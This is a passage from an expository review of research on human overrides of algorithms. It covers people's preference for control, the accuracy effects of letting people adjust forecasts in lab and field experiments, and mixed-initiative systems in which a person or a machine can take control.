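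The next table shows how many points the average answer moved towards the algorithm or the expert when that adviser offered the final say or the higher benefit.

| Experiment | Final say from algorithm | Final say from expert | Higher benefit from algorithm | Higher benefit from expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investing, imagined (211 people) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| Investing a real pound (210 people) | no detectable effect | no detectable effect | 2.04 | 1.85 |
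| Dating, imagined (210 people) | 1.70 | 1.69 | 1.30 | 1.21 |

The conflict is sharpest when the algorithm promises the better result but acts automatically, while the expert promises less but leaves the final say to the participant. Adding up the published averages gives a rough estimate of which one people would prefer. In the imagined investment, the estimate is about 5.5, a clear preference for the algorithm, so people would give up the final say for more profit. In dating, it is between 3 and 3.5, a slight preference for the expert, so on the whole people would not give up the final say for a better match.

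These weights depend on the amounts on offer. A 21% profit is seven times a 3% profit, and few people would give up the larger one for the right to approve a transaction. If the choice had been between 10% and 12%, the final say might have mattered more. The real investment was also small and over within a minute, so participants had little to protect and no basis for pressing the abort button.

Schaap and colleagues attribute the importance of control in dating to the decision having no agreed standard of success and touching on people's identity. They may be right, which would mean that people value deciding more when the decision is personal. But error correction could also explain why control matters more in dating than in share trading. People know whom they find attractive, which neither an algorithm nor an expert knows, so a right of refusal would let them reject a match who doesn't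 appeal to them. It would help them less in share trading, because few people know which shares will rise in the next minute. To tell the two explanations apart, an experiment would need a personal decision in which people's own knowledge is no help.

As in the 2018 experiment with a stranger's forecasts, people wanted control whether they were dealing with a human or a machine. Having the final say mattered about equally with the algorithm and with the expert, and the two effects were almost identical in dating. Participants showed no significant overall preference between the expert and the algorithm in either investment experiment, and only a slight preference for the expert in dating.

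### What people pay to decide for themselves

People who insist on making a decision themselves may believe they are better at it. To show that they value making the decision for its own sake, an experimenter has to know what they expect to lose by keeping it. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) used a quiz to measure this expected loss.

In an experiment described in the 2012 draft of *The Control Premium*, University of Delaware students were each paired with an anonymous partner. Each student would later answer ten logic questions, and the partner would answer ten different ones. Students first saw every question for 15 seconds, long enough to judge its difficulty but usually too short to solve it. They then estimated how likely they were to answer each of their own questions correctly, and how likely their partner was to answer each of the others. The payment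 rule made honest estimates the most profitable. They learned about the next stage only after making these estimates. In that stage, they made ten choices between two bets. One bet paid $20 if the student answered a particular question correctly, and the other paid $20 if the partner answered a different question correctly. The screen showed students their own earlier estimates but not the questions.

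The expected cost of betting on oneself is then easy to calculate:

expected cost = $20 × (estimated chance for partner − estimated chance for self)

If a student thinks she has a 60% chance of succeeding and her partner has a 70% chance, but she still bets on herself, she gives up $2 in expected winnings by her own estimates. Overconfidence can't explain that choice, because her 60% estimate already includes any overconfidence.

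According to the published results, people who cared only about money and believed their own estimates would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the choices. The students did so in 64.9%. On average, they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of what they expected to earn from the bets.

Owens and colleagues tested whether students had avoided betting on their partner only because they knew little about him. Some groups learned the partner's own estimate of his chances, and some also learned how well he had done in an earlier quiz and how many previous participants had got the question right. The extra information made little difference to the premium. Another group chose without making any estimates and bet on themselves even more often. Owens and colleagues suspect that seeing the numbers had discouraged people from making choices that would obviously cost them money. Because this group made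 no estimates, there is no way to tell how much of the increase was due to overconfidence.

People also vary widely around the average. More than 80% of the students in the draft followed a consistent rule, betting on themselves whenever the expected cost was below a certain amount. That amount was most often zero, but more than a quarter were willing to pay something, and a few would pay to avoid relying on themselves. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023) likewise found in a large online sample that people value choosing for its own sake but differ widely in how much. A minority with a strong taste for control could explain the results of the adjustment experiments, since a gain of 23 points requires only about a quarter of people to change their choice.

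Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured how much people value making a decision themselves. They first found the terms on which a person was indifferent between deciding and delegating to someone else. Each option amounted to a gamble with set payoffs and probabilities. They then asked the same person to value the two gambles with no decision attached. If she put a higher value on the gamble that came from delegating, she had been giving up the difference in order to decide. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites this study and work by Owens and colleagues as evidence that people keep control even at a material loss.

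Unlike the adjustment experiments, both of these experiments separate a wish for control from a belief that control brings better results. But the alternative was to rely on another person, so they don't show what people would pay to avoid relying on a machine. The similar results for algorithms and experts in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* suggest that the difference between relying on a person and relying on a machine may not be large.

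The quiz is harder to reconcile with the real-money investment, where having the final say had no detectable effect. The kind of control may explain the difference. A student who bet on herself made her pay depend on her own thinking, while an investor with the final say could only approve or cancel someone else's choice. People may pay to do something themselves but care much less about the right to refuse. If so, part of the students' apparent preference for making decisions was a preference for producing the results themselves.

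### Controls that do nothing

The idea that people respond to control they don't have goes back to the psychologist Ellen Langer. In her 1975 studies, people who had chosen their own lottery ticket were more reluctant to sell or exchange it than people who had received one at random, even though every ticket had the same chance of winning. Langer called this an illusion of control, and later writers took it to mean that choosing makes people feel more likely to win. If this applies to algorithms, people would accept an adjustable model because adjusting it, in itself, makes them expect success.

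Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control*, point out that people can have other reasons for keeping a ticket. Langer's tickets showed football players, letters or symbols, so people who chose their own may have liked it better. They may also have expected to feel worse if they gave up a ticket they had picked and it won.

A subtler problem with comparing people who choose and people who don't is that the choosers can be more confident even if choosing changes nobody's mind. Suppose 30 of 90 players believe, whatever the instructions say, that the middle one of three tickets is lucky. If they can choose, all 30 take it and feel confident. If the experimenter hands out tickets at random, only about 10 of the 30 get it. Choosers will then be more confident on average because more of them hold a ticket they already believed was lucky.

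Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people, at first expecting to confirm the illusion of control. In one, people either picked three numbers from 1 to 6 or received three at random, and won a small bonus if the computer drew one of them. Those who had picked rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, and the others at 5.45. In another, people could bet up to 50 cents on their number, and both groups bet 21 cents on average. The results were similar when the odds were hard to work out and when people chose between identical-looking chocolates. Having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it actually improved their chances. The few exceptions came from people who already believed that some options were luckier than others.

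These experiments are strong evidence against the view that choosing by itself creates false confidence. They are less relevant to adjustable forecasts, because a person's adjustments change the forecast and sometimes improve it. A forecaster can overestimate her ability to correct a model without believing that she can influence chance.

A feeling of control might also make people more comfortable without changing what they expect to happen. In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) tested a slider that supposedly adjusted how popular the posts in a Twitter feed were. For some participants, it only shuffled the posts. These participants were still about one point more satisfied, on a seven-point scale, than people with no slider, and they readily found explanations for how the posts matched the setting.

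That is a large effect, but a later study by some of the same researchers found almost no effect. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, had 762 American adults browse a feed for a minute. Some had a working slider, some had a fake one, and some had no setting. Others had a button that only swapped the first two threads, to test whether people enjoy clicking regardless of what the click does. On a seven-point scale, the largest average difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points.

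The difference between the two studies may come from a detail of the original design. Vaccaro and colleagues showed ten posts at a time, so even the fake slider may have been useful, because moving it brought up posts that participants could not otherwise have seen. In the later study, people could scroll through as many posts as they liked.

Hsu and colleagues also tested whether people like having a control even when they don't use it, as they should if they value control for its own sake. Only 28% of those given the fake slider used it. They were slightly more satisfied than people without a slider, apparently because they felt more in control, but those who ignored it were no more satisfied. In a smaller follow-up with 123 regular Twitter users, having a slider seemed to make even those who didn't use it feel more in control, but it didn't make them enjoy the feed more. Hsu and colleagues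 conclude that the small effect occurs because people expect the slider to improve the feed. However, participants chose whether to use the slider, so those who used it may have differed from those who didn't in ways the analysis missed.

So feeling in control and being satisfied don't always go together, and a study that measures one can't assume the other. The experiment was a weak test of reassurance, though, because people are unlikely to be very anxious about using Twitter for a minute, and the researchers did not measure unease. A control that does nothing might be more comforting when a person has more to lose. The hiring experiment by Zysk, Markus and colleagues, whose priority settings did nothing, came closer to testing this, but its result for control was inconclusive.

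Gubaydullina and colleagues suggest that researchers try giving users the illusion of control over an algorithm, which might make people more willing to use it without letting them make its forecasts worse. The Twitter results make this unpromising, even setting ethics aside, because the benefit was tiny. Hsu and colleagues also warn that people who discover a fake setting may stop trusting the real ones.

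### Whose result is it?

Ownership is the hardest of the four explanations to test. *Don't patronize me!* proposes that people have a preference for authorship, meaning they want their own actions to shape what happens to them, and that this is why they reject superior algorithms unless they can have a small effect on the prediction. This idea fits the 2018 results well. People could feel that a forecast is partly theirs after moving it by 2 percentiles, and moving it by 10 might not make it feel much more like theirs.

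Some economists have also found that people want to be free of interference, but this differs from wanting authorship. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid interference would reject an adjustable model too, because nearly all of the forecast still comes from the model. She might also resent help she never asked for, but people in the adjustment experiments could always turn the model down.

The evidence for authorship is still indirect. In most of the experiments, people chose the model before they had contributed anything, so a sense of ownership could have affected their choice only if they anticipated it. The exception is the third study of 2018, where people who had already adjusted forecasts later rated the model more highly, but they had also learned how hard the task was. The quiz results from Owens and colleagues are as consistent with authorship as with a liking for making decisions.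 In Cheng and Chouldechova's experiments, choosing the input factors did not make people more willing to use a model, although it is surely a contribution.

A cleaner test would let people contribute to a model but give them no further say in its forecasts. People could adjust the model's forecasts in one round, and the experimenter could build their typical corrections into the model. In the next round, they would choose between that version and one with a stranger's corrections. The experimenter would tell them that both versions were equally accurate and that they couldn't change either. A wish to correct errors, make decisions or feel in control would then give them little reason to prefer their own version. If they still preferred it, the most likely reason would be ownership.

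## What overrides do to accuracy

Letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts brings in users who would otherwise have relied on their own judgement. This improves accuracy if the algorithm forecasts better than they do. But people who would have accepted the forecasts unchanged can now adjust them too, and some of the changes users make will turn good forecasts into worse ones. Allowing adjustments improves overall accuracy only if the gain from extra users is larger than the loss from bad changes.

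### How much adjusters can get wrong

Some simple algebra shows where the balance lies. Let h be people's average error when they forecast alone, m the algorithm's average error, and a the average error of forecasts from people who may adjust the algorithm. Let p₀ be uptake when nobody may adjust and p₁ uptake when people may. Anyone who declines the algorithm forecasts alone, so the average error across the whole group is

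without adjustment: p₀m + (1 − p₀)h = h − p₀(h − m)

with adjustment: p₁a + (1 − p₁)h = h − p₁(h − a)

Adjustment therefore lowers the group's error when

p₁(h − a) > p₀(h − m)

The difference h − m is the algorithm's advantage over unaided people, and a − m is the part of that advantage that adjusters waste. The same condition in those terms is

(a − m) / (h − m) < 1 − p₀/p₁

In the laboratory study from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, letting people adjust the model's forecasts raised uptake from 32% to 76%. Adjusters could therefore lose up to 58% of the model's accuracy advantage before the option increased the group's average error. That advantage was about 7 percentiles, based on average errors of 17.5 for the model and 24.5 for people working alone in a later study from the same paper. With those figures, the group's average error would be about 22.3 without adjustment, and adjustment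 would lower it as long as the adjusted forecasts missed by less than about 21.6 on average. In the bicycle experiment, uptake rose from 51.1% to 73.9%, and adjusters could lose no more than 31% of the advantage because more people accepted the fixed model to begin with.

A tight limit on adjustments also limits the error they can add. Someone who may move a forecast by only 2 percentiles can add at most 2 percentiles of error. In the online study that tried this limit, uptake rose from 47% to 68%, which puts the break-even point at about 2.2 percentiles of added error. By these rough figures, the group would have been slightly more accurate overall even if every adjuster had moved every forecast the full 2 percentiles in the wrong direction. With a limit of 10 percentiles, bad adjustments could outweigh the benefit of higher uptake.

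The formula assumes that people who opt in resemble those who don't. The result depends most on how well the new users would have forecast alone. If those in the laboratory example would have missed by 20 percentiles rather than 24.5, the adjusted forecasts could miss by up to about 18.9 before the option did harm. That limit would be higher if the new users were unusually poor forecasters.

### Better than what?

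Bohlen and colleagues measured the average error of people's predictions in each group of their bicycle experiment, including both those who used the model and those who declined it.

| Rule | Average error, in bikes |
|---|---|
| Accept the model unchanged or forecast alone | 128.3 |
| Adjust the model by up to 50 bikes or forecast alone | 109.5 |
| See the model's predictions and change them freely | 100.0 |
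| Everyone accepts the model (not tested; its stated error) | about 80 |

People offered an adjustable model missed by almost 19 fewer bikes per prediction than people offered a fixed one, but they still did much worse than the model itself. Most of that gap probably comes from people who declined the model. If the model missed by exactly 80 bikes on these 20 predictions, the 45 people who declined the fixed version must have missed by about 179 on average, because their group's error was 128.3. If the 23 who declined the adjustable version did equally badly, the 65 who accepted it missed by only about 85. On those assumptions, their adjustments lost about 5% of the model's advantage, far less than the 31% that would have cancelled the benefit of allowing them. The estimate is rough, but even if the 23 had missed by only 150, the adjusters' error would be about 95, still below the break-even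 point of about 110.

If an employer can require staff to accept the model, p₀ is 1 and the condition becomes p₁(h − a) > h − m. Since p₁ can't be more than 1, allowing adjustments improves accuracy only if the adjusted forecasts are more accurate than the model's own. In the bicycle experiment they apparently weren't, on average. However, 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and 67 of those had its predictions to work from.

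*Man and machine* (2026) reviews a laboratory study by Green and Chen (2019) on predictions in criminal justice. In the study, people who received an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than people without them, but less accurately than the algorithm.

Organisations can't always force people to use an algorithm, since customers can go elsewhere and staff can find ways around a rule they dislike. But there are ways to raise uptake without letting people change the algorithm's output. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in the journal *Management Science*, describes a hiring experiment by Dargnies and colleagues (2024) in which managers could delegate to an algorithm. Feedback on their own hiring performance raised the share who did so from 34% to 50%. An organisation that can get much of the extra uptake that overrides would bring in this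 way has less reason to accept the loss of accuracy from bad adjustments.

### Changing the wrong forecasts

In the experiment by Sele and Chugunova, permission to adjust recommendations could improve accuracy only through the changes people made, not by leading more people to choose the algorithm. The 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted maths results from the same kind of student profiles as in the 2018 experiments. Permission to adjust raised the share of choices that favoured the algorithm over another person by 7 percentage points, but the two sources' recommendations never differed by more than 2 percentiles, so participants who switched to the algorithm received almost the same advice as the other person would have given them.

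Predictions missed by 17.4 percentiles on average when participants had to accept the recommendation and by 18.0 when they could change it. That is a small loss, and the people who could make changes were more confident in their predictions (48 on a scale of 100, against 41). More worryingly, they adjusted 64% of the recommendations with smaller errors but only 60% of those that were off by 26 percentiles or more. When they did change one of these bad recommendations, they moved it by 9.6 percentiles on average, compared with 11.3 for the others. A human who behaves like this is little use for stopping an automated system's worst errors, which matters for laws that require a human in the loop.

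Carelessness is probably not the main reason, because participants had no way to tell which forecasts were badly wrong. They saw only the information that the algorithm used, and they got no feedback. A student who did far better than her profile suggested looked the same as other students with that profile.

Blind adjustments do the most damage to accurate forecasts. If someone moves a forecast by 10 percentiles without knowing whether it is too high or too low, a forecast that was off by 30 ends up off by either 20 or 40, which still averages 30. A forecast that was off by 2 ends up off by 8 or 12, an average of 10. In general, if both directions are equally likely to be right, the average error after the change is the larger of the original error and the size of the change. This may be why the participants in Zurich lost so little accuracy overall despite changing 63% of the recommendations.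 Many of the forecasts they changed were already so far off that a blind change would not increase their average error.

Participants in that experiment had nothing to add to the algorithm. People who do know something extra often fail to make good use of it, and Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, offer an explanation. They propose that people settle on a fixed compromise between the algorithm's forecast and their own:

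final forecast = w × algorithm's forecast + (1 − w) × own forecast

Someone who uses the same weight w every time will change the algorithm's forecast too much when they have no extra information and too little when they do. For example, a shop manager might always settle halfway between the algorithm's forecast and her own. On an ordinary Saturday, the algorithm forecasts 100 sales and she guesses 140 for no particular reason. She settles on 120, when she should have stayed close to 100. On the Saturday of a street festival that isn't in the algorithm's data, it forecasts 100 again and she expects 200. She settles on 150, when she should have gone most of the way to 200.

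Balakrishnan and colleagues had people forecast demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended towards a fixed compromise between their own forecasts and the algorithm's, which raised their prediction error by between 20% and 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which inputs the algorithm used cut their error by 25%. In a third, steering people away from averaging and towards departing from the algorithm only when they had information it lacked cut their error by 34%.

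This result is more encouraging for transparency than that of the bicycle experiment, where graphs of the model's workings had no detectable effect on uptake or accuracy. The two results are compatible because the bicycle forecasters had the same six facts as the model, so understanding how it worked could not help them identify information the model lacked. A list of inputs is useful to people who have other information, because they can check whether the algorithm already uses it.

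People can also give an algorithm too little weight when it is most likely to be right. In an interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes giving fact-checkers an AI system's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the estimate was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the system alone. Giving the estimate the same weight every time would produce this pattern, but so would a general distrust of AI.

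### What people know that the algorithm doesn't

Companies that forecast demand can check whether overrides help, because their systems store the original forecast, the adjusted one and the eventual sales. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. Planners had adjusted 75% of them, according to *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007), an account of the same study for practitioners. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy at three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests wishful thinking about sales.

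Planners may make large changes when they know about something specific, such as a promotion or a lost customer, and small ones out of habit. Later evidence supports this only in part. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments improved accuracy for only just over half of products. Large downward changes again did well. But there was little evidence that forecasters made good use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and they often seemed to react to irrelevant cues. These results are less favourable to human judgement than the 2009 results, and they are based on more data.

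Decisions about stock and prices are harder to judge, because nobody can see what a product would have earned if the company had made the other choice. An experiment is the best way to find out. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes one at an American chain of car-parts shops. An algorithm marked slow-selling parts for removal from the shelves, and the company's buyers rejected more than half of its choices. For 12 months, the company followed the buyers' overrides in some shops and ignored them in others that the researchers picked at random.

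Shops that followed the overrides made 5.77% less profit, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). But for parts that were new to the market, overrides raised profit by more than 23%. The algorithm had little sales history for these parts, while buyers could talk to suppliers. Manufacturers learn early which parts wear out because dealers do the repairs during a car's warranty period and order parts directly from them. Overrides lowered profit overall because most of the chain's parts were not new. Allowing overrides only for new parts would presumably have kept the gain and avoided most of the loss.

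In a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, people intervened at an earlier stage. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan and colleagues, 2025) reports that merchants could change the demand forecasts an inventory algorithm used to set stock levels. Profit rose by an average of 4.92% compared with full automation. The benefit was greatest for products with high margins, little sales history or large suppliers, which again suggests that merchants had information the algorithm lacked. The two experiments involved different decisions, so their results may differ for reasons other than whether people changed the algorithm's inputs or its outputs. Kesavan and colleagues also found that more accurate forecasts did not necessarily bring higher profits. A forecast that is a little too high may be better than one that is a little too low if running out of a profitable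 part costs more than storing it.

In government offices, too, managers may know things that no database contains, such as who is overloaded or who has dealt with a similar company before. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency in which either a manager or an algorithm assigned cases to analysts. The share of cases that analysts finished on time was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm. The experiment compared a manager with an algorithm working alone, so it doesn't show how well managers would correct the algorithm's assignments.

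### Telling good overrides from bad ones

If some overrides help and others do harm, a company would like to tell them apart before acting on them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, tried to do this at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer. An algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country. Managers who follow a particular kind of clothing can override it, but only to lower the price, and they apply the same discount in every country. They may spot that a style is going out of fashion before it shows up in the sales data, but a discount that makes sense in one country can be wasteful in another.

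The company ranked the managers' overrides by comparing the profit margin it expected at their price with the margin it expected at the algorithm's. In the first experiment, it took the half that looked worst, about 33,000 products, and for 15 days ignored the managers' prices on a random selection. The managers didn't know. Blocking these overrides raised profit by 237%, although revenue fell by 60%. (Some of the products would otherwise have lost money, so the percentage starts from a low base.)

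The second experiment covered 650,000 products and lasted 13 days. This time the company blocked every override in the test group, whatever its rank. Doing so had no significant effect on profit overall, but blocking the overrides in the better half of the ranking reduced profit. Huelden and colleagues conclude that a company can do better by filtering overrides than by accepting or refusing them all. The evidence for the filter is good, but two weeks is a short time to judge a discount. Managers often cut prices to avoid unsold stock, and the benefit may not appear until the end of the season.

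Such a filter might also catch overrides that have little to do with forecasting. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a retailer whose managers could overrule a model that recommended which products to stock. When they overruled it for the company's own shops, they chose to stock less 7% of the time. For independent shops they did so 37% of the time, in line with what the owners wanted, and those shops often went without products that would probably have sold. The managers may have known what would sell but preferred to keep the owners happy.

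People can also waste good information by doing nothing. In a study of hotels by Garcia and colleagues (2025), which the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises, managers received recommended prices but could keep the old price with almost no effort. They had valuable knowledge that the algorithm lacked, but they updated prices so rarely that the hotels would have earned more by fully automating pricing. By contrast, Bianchi and Brière (2024) found that letting investors ignore automated suggestions for rebalancing their savings cost very little compared with full automation.

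Ordinary experience may not teach people whether their overrides help. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) use a mathematical model to show how a decision-maker who keeps overruling a machine can never learn whether it is better than she is. For example, a buyer who keeps a part in stock never sees what the shop would have earned without it. The car-parts chain and Zalando addressed this problem by ignoring some overrides at random and comparing the results.

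## Designs in which person and machine can both take over

In the experiments described so far, only the person could intervene. A model couldn't take over when a forecaster was tired or guessing, for example. People often override decisions they should leave alone, so a designer may want the machine to be able to intervene too. The machine then has to determine when to intervene, usually with incomplete information about what the person wants.

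### When to act, ask or wait

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz has the program decide whether to step in by estimating what the user probably wants. His example is LookOut, a program that worked inside Microsoft's email and calendar software. LookOut was trained on about 1,000 sample messages, half of them about scheduling. When someone opened a message, it estimated from the text how likely they were to want their calendar. It could then wait, ask whether the user wanted help, or draft an appointment for the user to correct.

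Leaving out the option of asking, there are four possible outcomes, because the program either acts or waits and the user either wants the action or doesn't. If p is the probability that the user wants it, and u is how good each outcome is for the user, then

value of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

value of waiting = p × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(wait, unwanted)

Only the differences between acting and waiting matter. Let G be the gain from a wanted action, u(act, wanted) − u(wait, wanted), and let C be the cost of an unwanted one, u(wait, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). Acting is better when pG is larger than (1 − p)C, which means when

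p > C / (G + C)

Suppose that opening the calendar saves the user ten seconds if they want it and wastes twenty if they don't. The program should then act only if p, the probability that the user wants the calendar, is above 2/3. At 60% it would lose the user two seconds on average, and at 70% it would save one.

Asking first avoids unwanted actions, but the user has to spend time answering. If answering takes two seconds, asking saves 10p − 2 seconds on average, since the user gets the calendar only when she wants it. Asking is therefore better than waiting when p is above 20%. Acting without asking is better still only when the expected waste, 20 × (1 − p) seconds, is less than the two seconds spent answering, so p must be above 90%. The program should wait below 20%, ask between 20% and 90%, and act above 90%. If answering took more than about 6.7 seconds, asking would never be the best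 choice in this example. LookOut followed the same order, preparing the appointment when its confidence was high and asking when it was lower.

When a question takes the user little time to answer, the program therefore needs to be more certain before acting without permission, here 90% instead of 67%. It can act with less certainty when people can easily refuse or correct what it does. If the user could close an unwanted calendar in five seconds instead of twenty, and the program had no way to ask, it could act on any probability above 1/3. Horvitz recommends designs in which wrong guesses cause little trouble. For example, when LookOut couldn't tell which day a message meant, it opened the most likely week and left the rest to the user.

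However, the rule depends on counting the right drawbacks. Wasted seconds are easy to count, but it is harder to measure how much someone minds when a machine takes over in the middle of a task.

### Two hundred searchers and one supervisor

Engineers also build systems in which only the machine can switch control. *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control* (Hardin and Goodrich, 2009) compares this design with human-initiative and mixed-initiative designs in a simulated wilderness search. A supervisor had ten minutes to find five missing people with the help of 200 robotic searchers. The searchers also reported objects they found, and the supervisor had to pick out those from the missing people's backpacks.

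Under machine-only control, the searchers chose where to look and gathered around any object the supervisor had identified as a backpack item. Under supervisor-only control, the supervisor decided how much independence the searchers had and could send them to particular areas, where they stopped and waited for orders when they finished. Under mixed initiative, the supervisor could redirect any searcher, but those without orders carried on by themselves.

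The first experiment, with 12 participants, found no detectable difference in the main task. For the second, with 18 participants, Hardin and Goodrich made the searchers slower and their sensors weaker, so where they looked mattered more. Mixed initiative then had the highest probability of success, about 57%, calculated from where the searchers had been. Supervisor-only control came second and machine-only control last. Mixed initiative and supervisor-only control did about equally well in the number of people actually found.

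The supervisors were better than the searchers at choosing promising areas but worse at keeping the searchers busy. The searchers covered almost 90% of the terrain when left to themselves, but most of what they found was irrelevant. When only the supervisor could change their instructions, they stood idle 18% of the time, and reported objects waited far longer for a decision because the supervisor was busy directing the searchers.

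Supervisors also made bad overrides. They often called in searchers from far away when others were free nearby, which wasted travel time. With 200 searchers this did little harm, because the rest kept looking. Hardin and Goodrich conclude that mixed initiative works when people and machines are good at different things, when the machines can make progress without waiting for orders, and when the person can quickly see and change what the machines are doing. Their experiments measured only performance, so they don't show which arrangement the supervisors would have chosen.

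### One operator and one robot

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, plant workers with only brief training drove robots through the damaged buildings by remote control, although the robots were capable of some autonomy. *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2021) attributes this to a lack of trust in autonomous systems. In a series of experiments at the University of Birmingham, Chiou and various colleagues looked for a better way to divide the work between operator and robot.

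Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) began with human initiative, where the operator decides when to switch control. In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, they had people steer a simulated robot through a maze and back, and analysed data from 23 of them. Participants drove with a joystick on one run, clicked on destinations and let the robot find its own way on another, and could switch between the two with a button on a third. In one part of the maze, sensor noise made the robot's own navigation worse. In another, the operator had to compare pictures of rotated objects while the robot was moving.

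Operators did best when they could switch between steering by joystick and letting the robot navigate. They finished in 414 seconds on average, compared with 430 using only the joystick and 484 with the robot navigating by itself. They had 0.6 collisions per run, as few as when the robot navigated by itself, compared with 2.4 by joystick. They rated switching as more demanding than leaving the navigation to the robot but less demanding than using the joystick. Many told the researchers that they strongly preferred switching because it was "more fun". This is some evidence that they were willing to use the system, but it comes from informal conversations and the paper gives no count.

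For mixed initiative, the researchers added a program that compared the robot's progress towards its destination with an ideal driver's. If the robot fell too far behind, the program switched control from the operator to the robot or the other way round. The operator could switch back at once. Sixteen of the original participants returned about seven months later to try this version and one in which only the program could switch control. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, then drove a real robot through a corridor and offices in search of toy animals that represented living and dead victims.

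| Experiment | Who could switch | Time to finish | Workload rating | Switches per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot, 16 people | operator only | 419 s | 44 | 10.4 |
| Simulated robot, 16 people | operator or program | 374 s | 33 | 13.6 |
| Simulated robot, 16 people | program only | 392 s | 29 | 3.1 |
| Real robot, 12 people | nobody (joystick only) | 366 s | 39 | none |
| Real robot, 12 people | operator only | 328 s | 26 | 9.1 |
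| Real robot, 12 people | operator or program | 350 s | 30 | 15.1 |

In the simulation, mixed initiative was fastest. But everyone had done the human-initiative runs first, months earlier, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The program made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average mixed-initiative run. Chiou and colleagues suggest that having it there still helped, because operators could concentrate on the pictures knowing that the robot wouldn't sit idle for long.

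In the experiment with the real robot, everyone used all three versions in varying order, which removes the problem of practice. The advantage of mixed initiative disappeared. Human initiative was clearly faster than the joystick. Mixed initiative fell between the two and did not differ reliably from either, although an experiment with 12 people could have missed a real difference.

The researchers blame a conflict over control. Some operators drove up to a hazard sign to read it, and others took their time manoeuvring past a box that partly blocked a doorway. The program detected only that the robot was no longer heading for its destination, so it took over, and the operators took control back. Runs in which the program switched control more often lasted longer, though this may also be because it stepped in more often for people who were already struggling. Participants generally trusted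 the program, but they felt it kept them from driving freely and found it intrusive at times. Others thought it unnecessary, since pressing a button was easy enough.

In Horvitz's terms, the program treated slow progress as proof that the operator wanted help, instead of estimating how likely that was. An operator who has stopped to read a sign makes as little progress as one who is busy with another task, but only the second is likely to welcome a takeover. Chiou and colleagues propose programs that try to infer what the operator is doing, explain the reason for a proposed switch, and let the operator refuse it in the middle of a manoeuvre.

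People may get used to such a robot. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) had ten people drive a simulated human-initiative robot and ten others a simulated mixed-initiative one, each over the same course five times. With mixed initiative, average trust in the robot rose from 4.60 to 4.90 on a five-point scale, and operators also became more confident in themselves and felt that they and the robot understood each other better. With human initiative, average trust rose from 4.35 to 4.55, an increase that could be due to chance.

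Trust rose by similar amounts with mixed initiative and human initiative (0.30 and 0.20), and the two groups' average trust over all five runs did not differ significantly. These results don't establish that only mixed initiative builds trust, but the study does show that people can become comfortable with a robot that sometimes takes over, at least when it mostly does so at sensible moments.

### Which way control passes

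A machine can take over when a person stops paying attention, or it can hand control back to make them pay attention again. In *Adaptive automation*, Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018) tested both in a simple driving simulator. Thirty-one people (average age 26) steered a car along a winding road at a fixed 70 km/h. Six times on each drive, they had to change the CD in a player beside the wheel when they heard a beep. An eye tracker recorded when they looked away from the road.

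Each person drove three times. On one drive they did all the steering. On the "Backup" drive they steered until they had looked away from the road for 1.5 seconds, and the car then steered until they had looked at the road for 4.5 seconds in total. On the "Forced" drive the car normally steered, and it handed control to drivers when they looked away.

| Drive | Share of time the car steered | Largest drift from lane centre (median) | Workload (median) | Preferred by |
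|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0% | 2.49 m | 47% | 8 people (26%) |
| Backup | 22% | 1.67 m | 32% | 22 people (71%) |
| Forced | 76% | 3.14 m | 47% | 1 person (3%) |

The version with the most automation was by far the least popular, even though it kept the car closest to the middle of the lane on average because the car steered most of the time. It made people steer just when their eyes and one hand were busy with a CD, whereas the popular version reduced their work at that moment. People found driving with the most automated version as demanding as steering all the way themselves.

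The study can't fully separate the effect of the handover's direction from that of the amount of automation, since Backup also steered for much less of the time than Forced. People might prefer a little automation to a lot. But the workload ratings and the large drifts during manual steering on the Forced drive suggest that the handovers were the main problem. The steering wheel made the handovers worse because it didn't turn while the car was driving itself, so the car could lurch when the driver took over.

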